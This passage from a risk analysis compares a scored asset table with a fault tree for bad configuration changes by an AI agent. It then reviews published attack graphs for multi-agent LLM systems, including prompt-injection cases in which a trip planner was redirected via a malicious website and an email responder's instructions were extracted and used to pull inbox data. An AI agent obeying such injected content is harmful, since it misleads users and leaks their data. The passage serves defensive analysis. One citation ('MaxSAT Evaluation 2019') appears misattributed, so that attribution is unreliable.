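| Asset | Scored table | Importance for a bad change, with gate |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration state | 300 | Not in the tree |
| Write credentials | 200 | 0.989 |
| Approval records | 200 | 0.528 |
| Audit logs and rollback copies | 200 | 0 (2.6 and 1.7 in outage minutes) |
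| Telemetry, retrieval sources | 150 | 0.013 |
| Prompts and memory | 40 | 0.010 |
| Model weights | 30 | 0.009 |

The tree omits configuration state because a bad change alters the running settings, which makes them part of the top event. The master copy of the intended settings does belong in the tree, since software may install an altered copy without the agent or an approval. Adding the master copy with a probability of 0.02 raises the chance of a bad change to 0.050 and gives the master copy an importance of 0.969, close to that of credentials. The scored table also counted honest mistakes, such as the one at Rogers, while the tree covers only attacks.

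Telemetry and retrieval sources rank differently under the two methods because the scored table rated how easily an outsider can reach them and how much damage could follow, but not what else has to fail first, which the tree shows. The methods agree on these assets for leakage through read tools, or for an agent without a gate, because nothing else has to fail in those cases.

Approval records tie with credentials in the scored table but are only about half as important in the tree, because an attacker who forges an approval still needs a harmful proposal. The tree probably understates the importance of approval records, because they may also authorise changes by engineers, and a forged entry could mislead an engineer without involving the agent.

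Both methods also rank model weights last, but by different margins. The weights' score is a fifth of telemetry's, but their Birnbaum importance is more than two thirds of telemetry's, because Birnbaum's measure doesn't account for how rarely anyone tampers with a hosted model. Telemetry's improvement potential is about 40 times that of the weights.

The scored table and the tree for a bad change rank audit logs and rollback copies differently because they consider different harms. The table scores both high because of leakage, which the tree leaves out. In the leakage tree, rollback copies tie with credentials, as they do in the table.

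### Published graphs of agents and networks

The closest published work on agents is *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025), which extends MulVAL to applications made of several LLM agents. The analyst describes the agents, their connections and their models as facts, and rules then derive what an attacker could reach. One rule marks an agent as open to prompt injection if it takes input from users, its model has a known weakness, and nothing filters the input. Another lets the attack continue to the next agent in the chain.

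Gandhi and colleagues tried this on a trip planner and an automatic email responder. In the trip planner, an injected request sent a research agent to a malicious website. Each agent did little more than pass the false information on, but the final itinerary directed the traveller to a place the attacker had chosen. In the email responder, the attacker extracted the agents' instructions with one message, then used them in a second to obtain data from the inbox.

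The tool reproduced these attack paths, but the researchers had written the rules for these scenarios. The result shows that the method can represent such attacks, but not that it would discover unfamiliar ones. The tool's database of model weaknesses had 44 records, drawn from three papers and the researchers' own attacks.

Gandhi and colleagues rank agents by multiplying the number of connections each has by the published success rate of attacks on its model. Birnbaum's measure instead captures whether the harm depends on a part. The provider's approval records have one important connection, to the gate, so counting connections would rank them low.

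Nagaraja and Bahsi built a separate tree for each of three harms: manipulated medical guidance, leaked patient records and loss of access. They use the exploitability of the easiest step where an attacker has alternatives, and that of the hardest where an attacker needs several steps. Many paths have baseline scores of around 7.5 out of 10, but the trees show that these paths fail at different points and need different defences.

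In their analysis of prompt injection, hardening one of the five ways to reach the model's input helped little, because attackers could use the other four. Hardening all five cut the attack path's exploitability score from 3.89 to 1.62. Adding checks and human approval at the injection step did not lower it further, because the score depends only on the hardest step.

That rule is easy to apply, but it ignores the number of alternatives and the extra difficulty of needing two compromises at once. If the provider used it on its six probabilities, the chance of a bad change with a gate would be 0.02 instead of 0.031, and lowering the telemetry probability from 0.3 to 0.05 would not change the result.

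For general-purpose agents, *SoK* draws a causal graph from attacker-controlled content to an unsafe action and marks the arrows that a defence could cut. Engelberg and colleagues' asset score, described earlier, uses a graph of identities, machines and data stores. Software follows the connections outward from a compromised asset to find what else the compromise could damage.

Work on networks and industrial systems is older. Gandhi and colleagues cite Dixit and colleagues, who used MulVAL to study security risks in the core of 5G mobile networks. *Identifying Security-Critical Cyber-Physical Components in Industrial Control Systems* (2019) tested a related method on part of a real water transport network. The method gives each component an attack cost and finds the set with the lowest total cost that an attacker could compromise to disable a chosen target.

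*MaxSAT Evaluation 2019* (2019) illustrates the method with a control program that needs program b and at least one of two sensors. Disabling b would be enough, but the cheapest attack disables both sensors, at a cost of 4. The smallest cut set is therefore not always the one to defend first. At the provider, an attacker could steal the write login in one step, or file a false ticket and forge its approval in two. If filing the ticket cost 1, forging the approval 8 and stealing the login 10, the two-step attack would be cheaper. Once the provider had raised the cost of forgery to 9, further spending on the approval system alone would not make the cheapest attack any harder.
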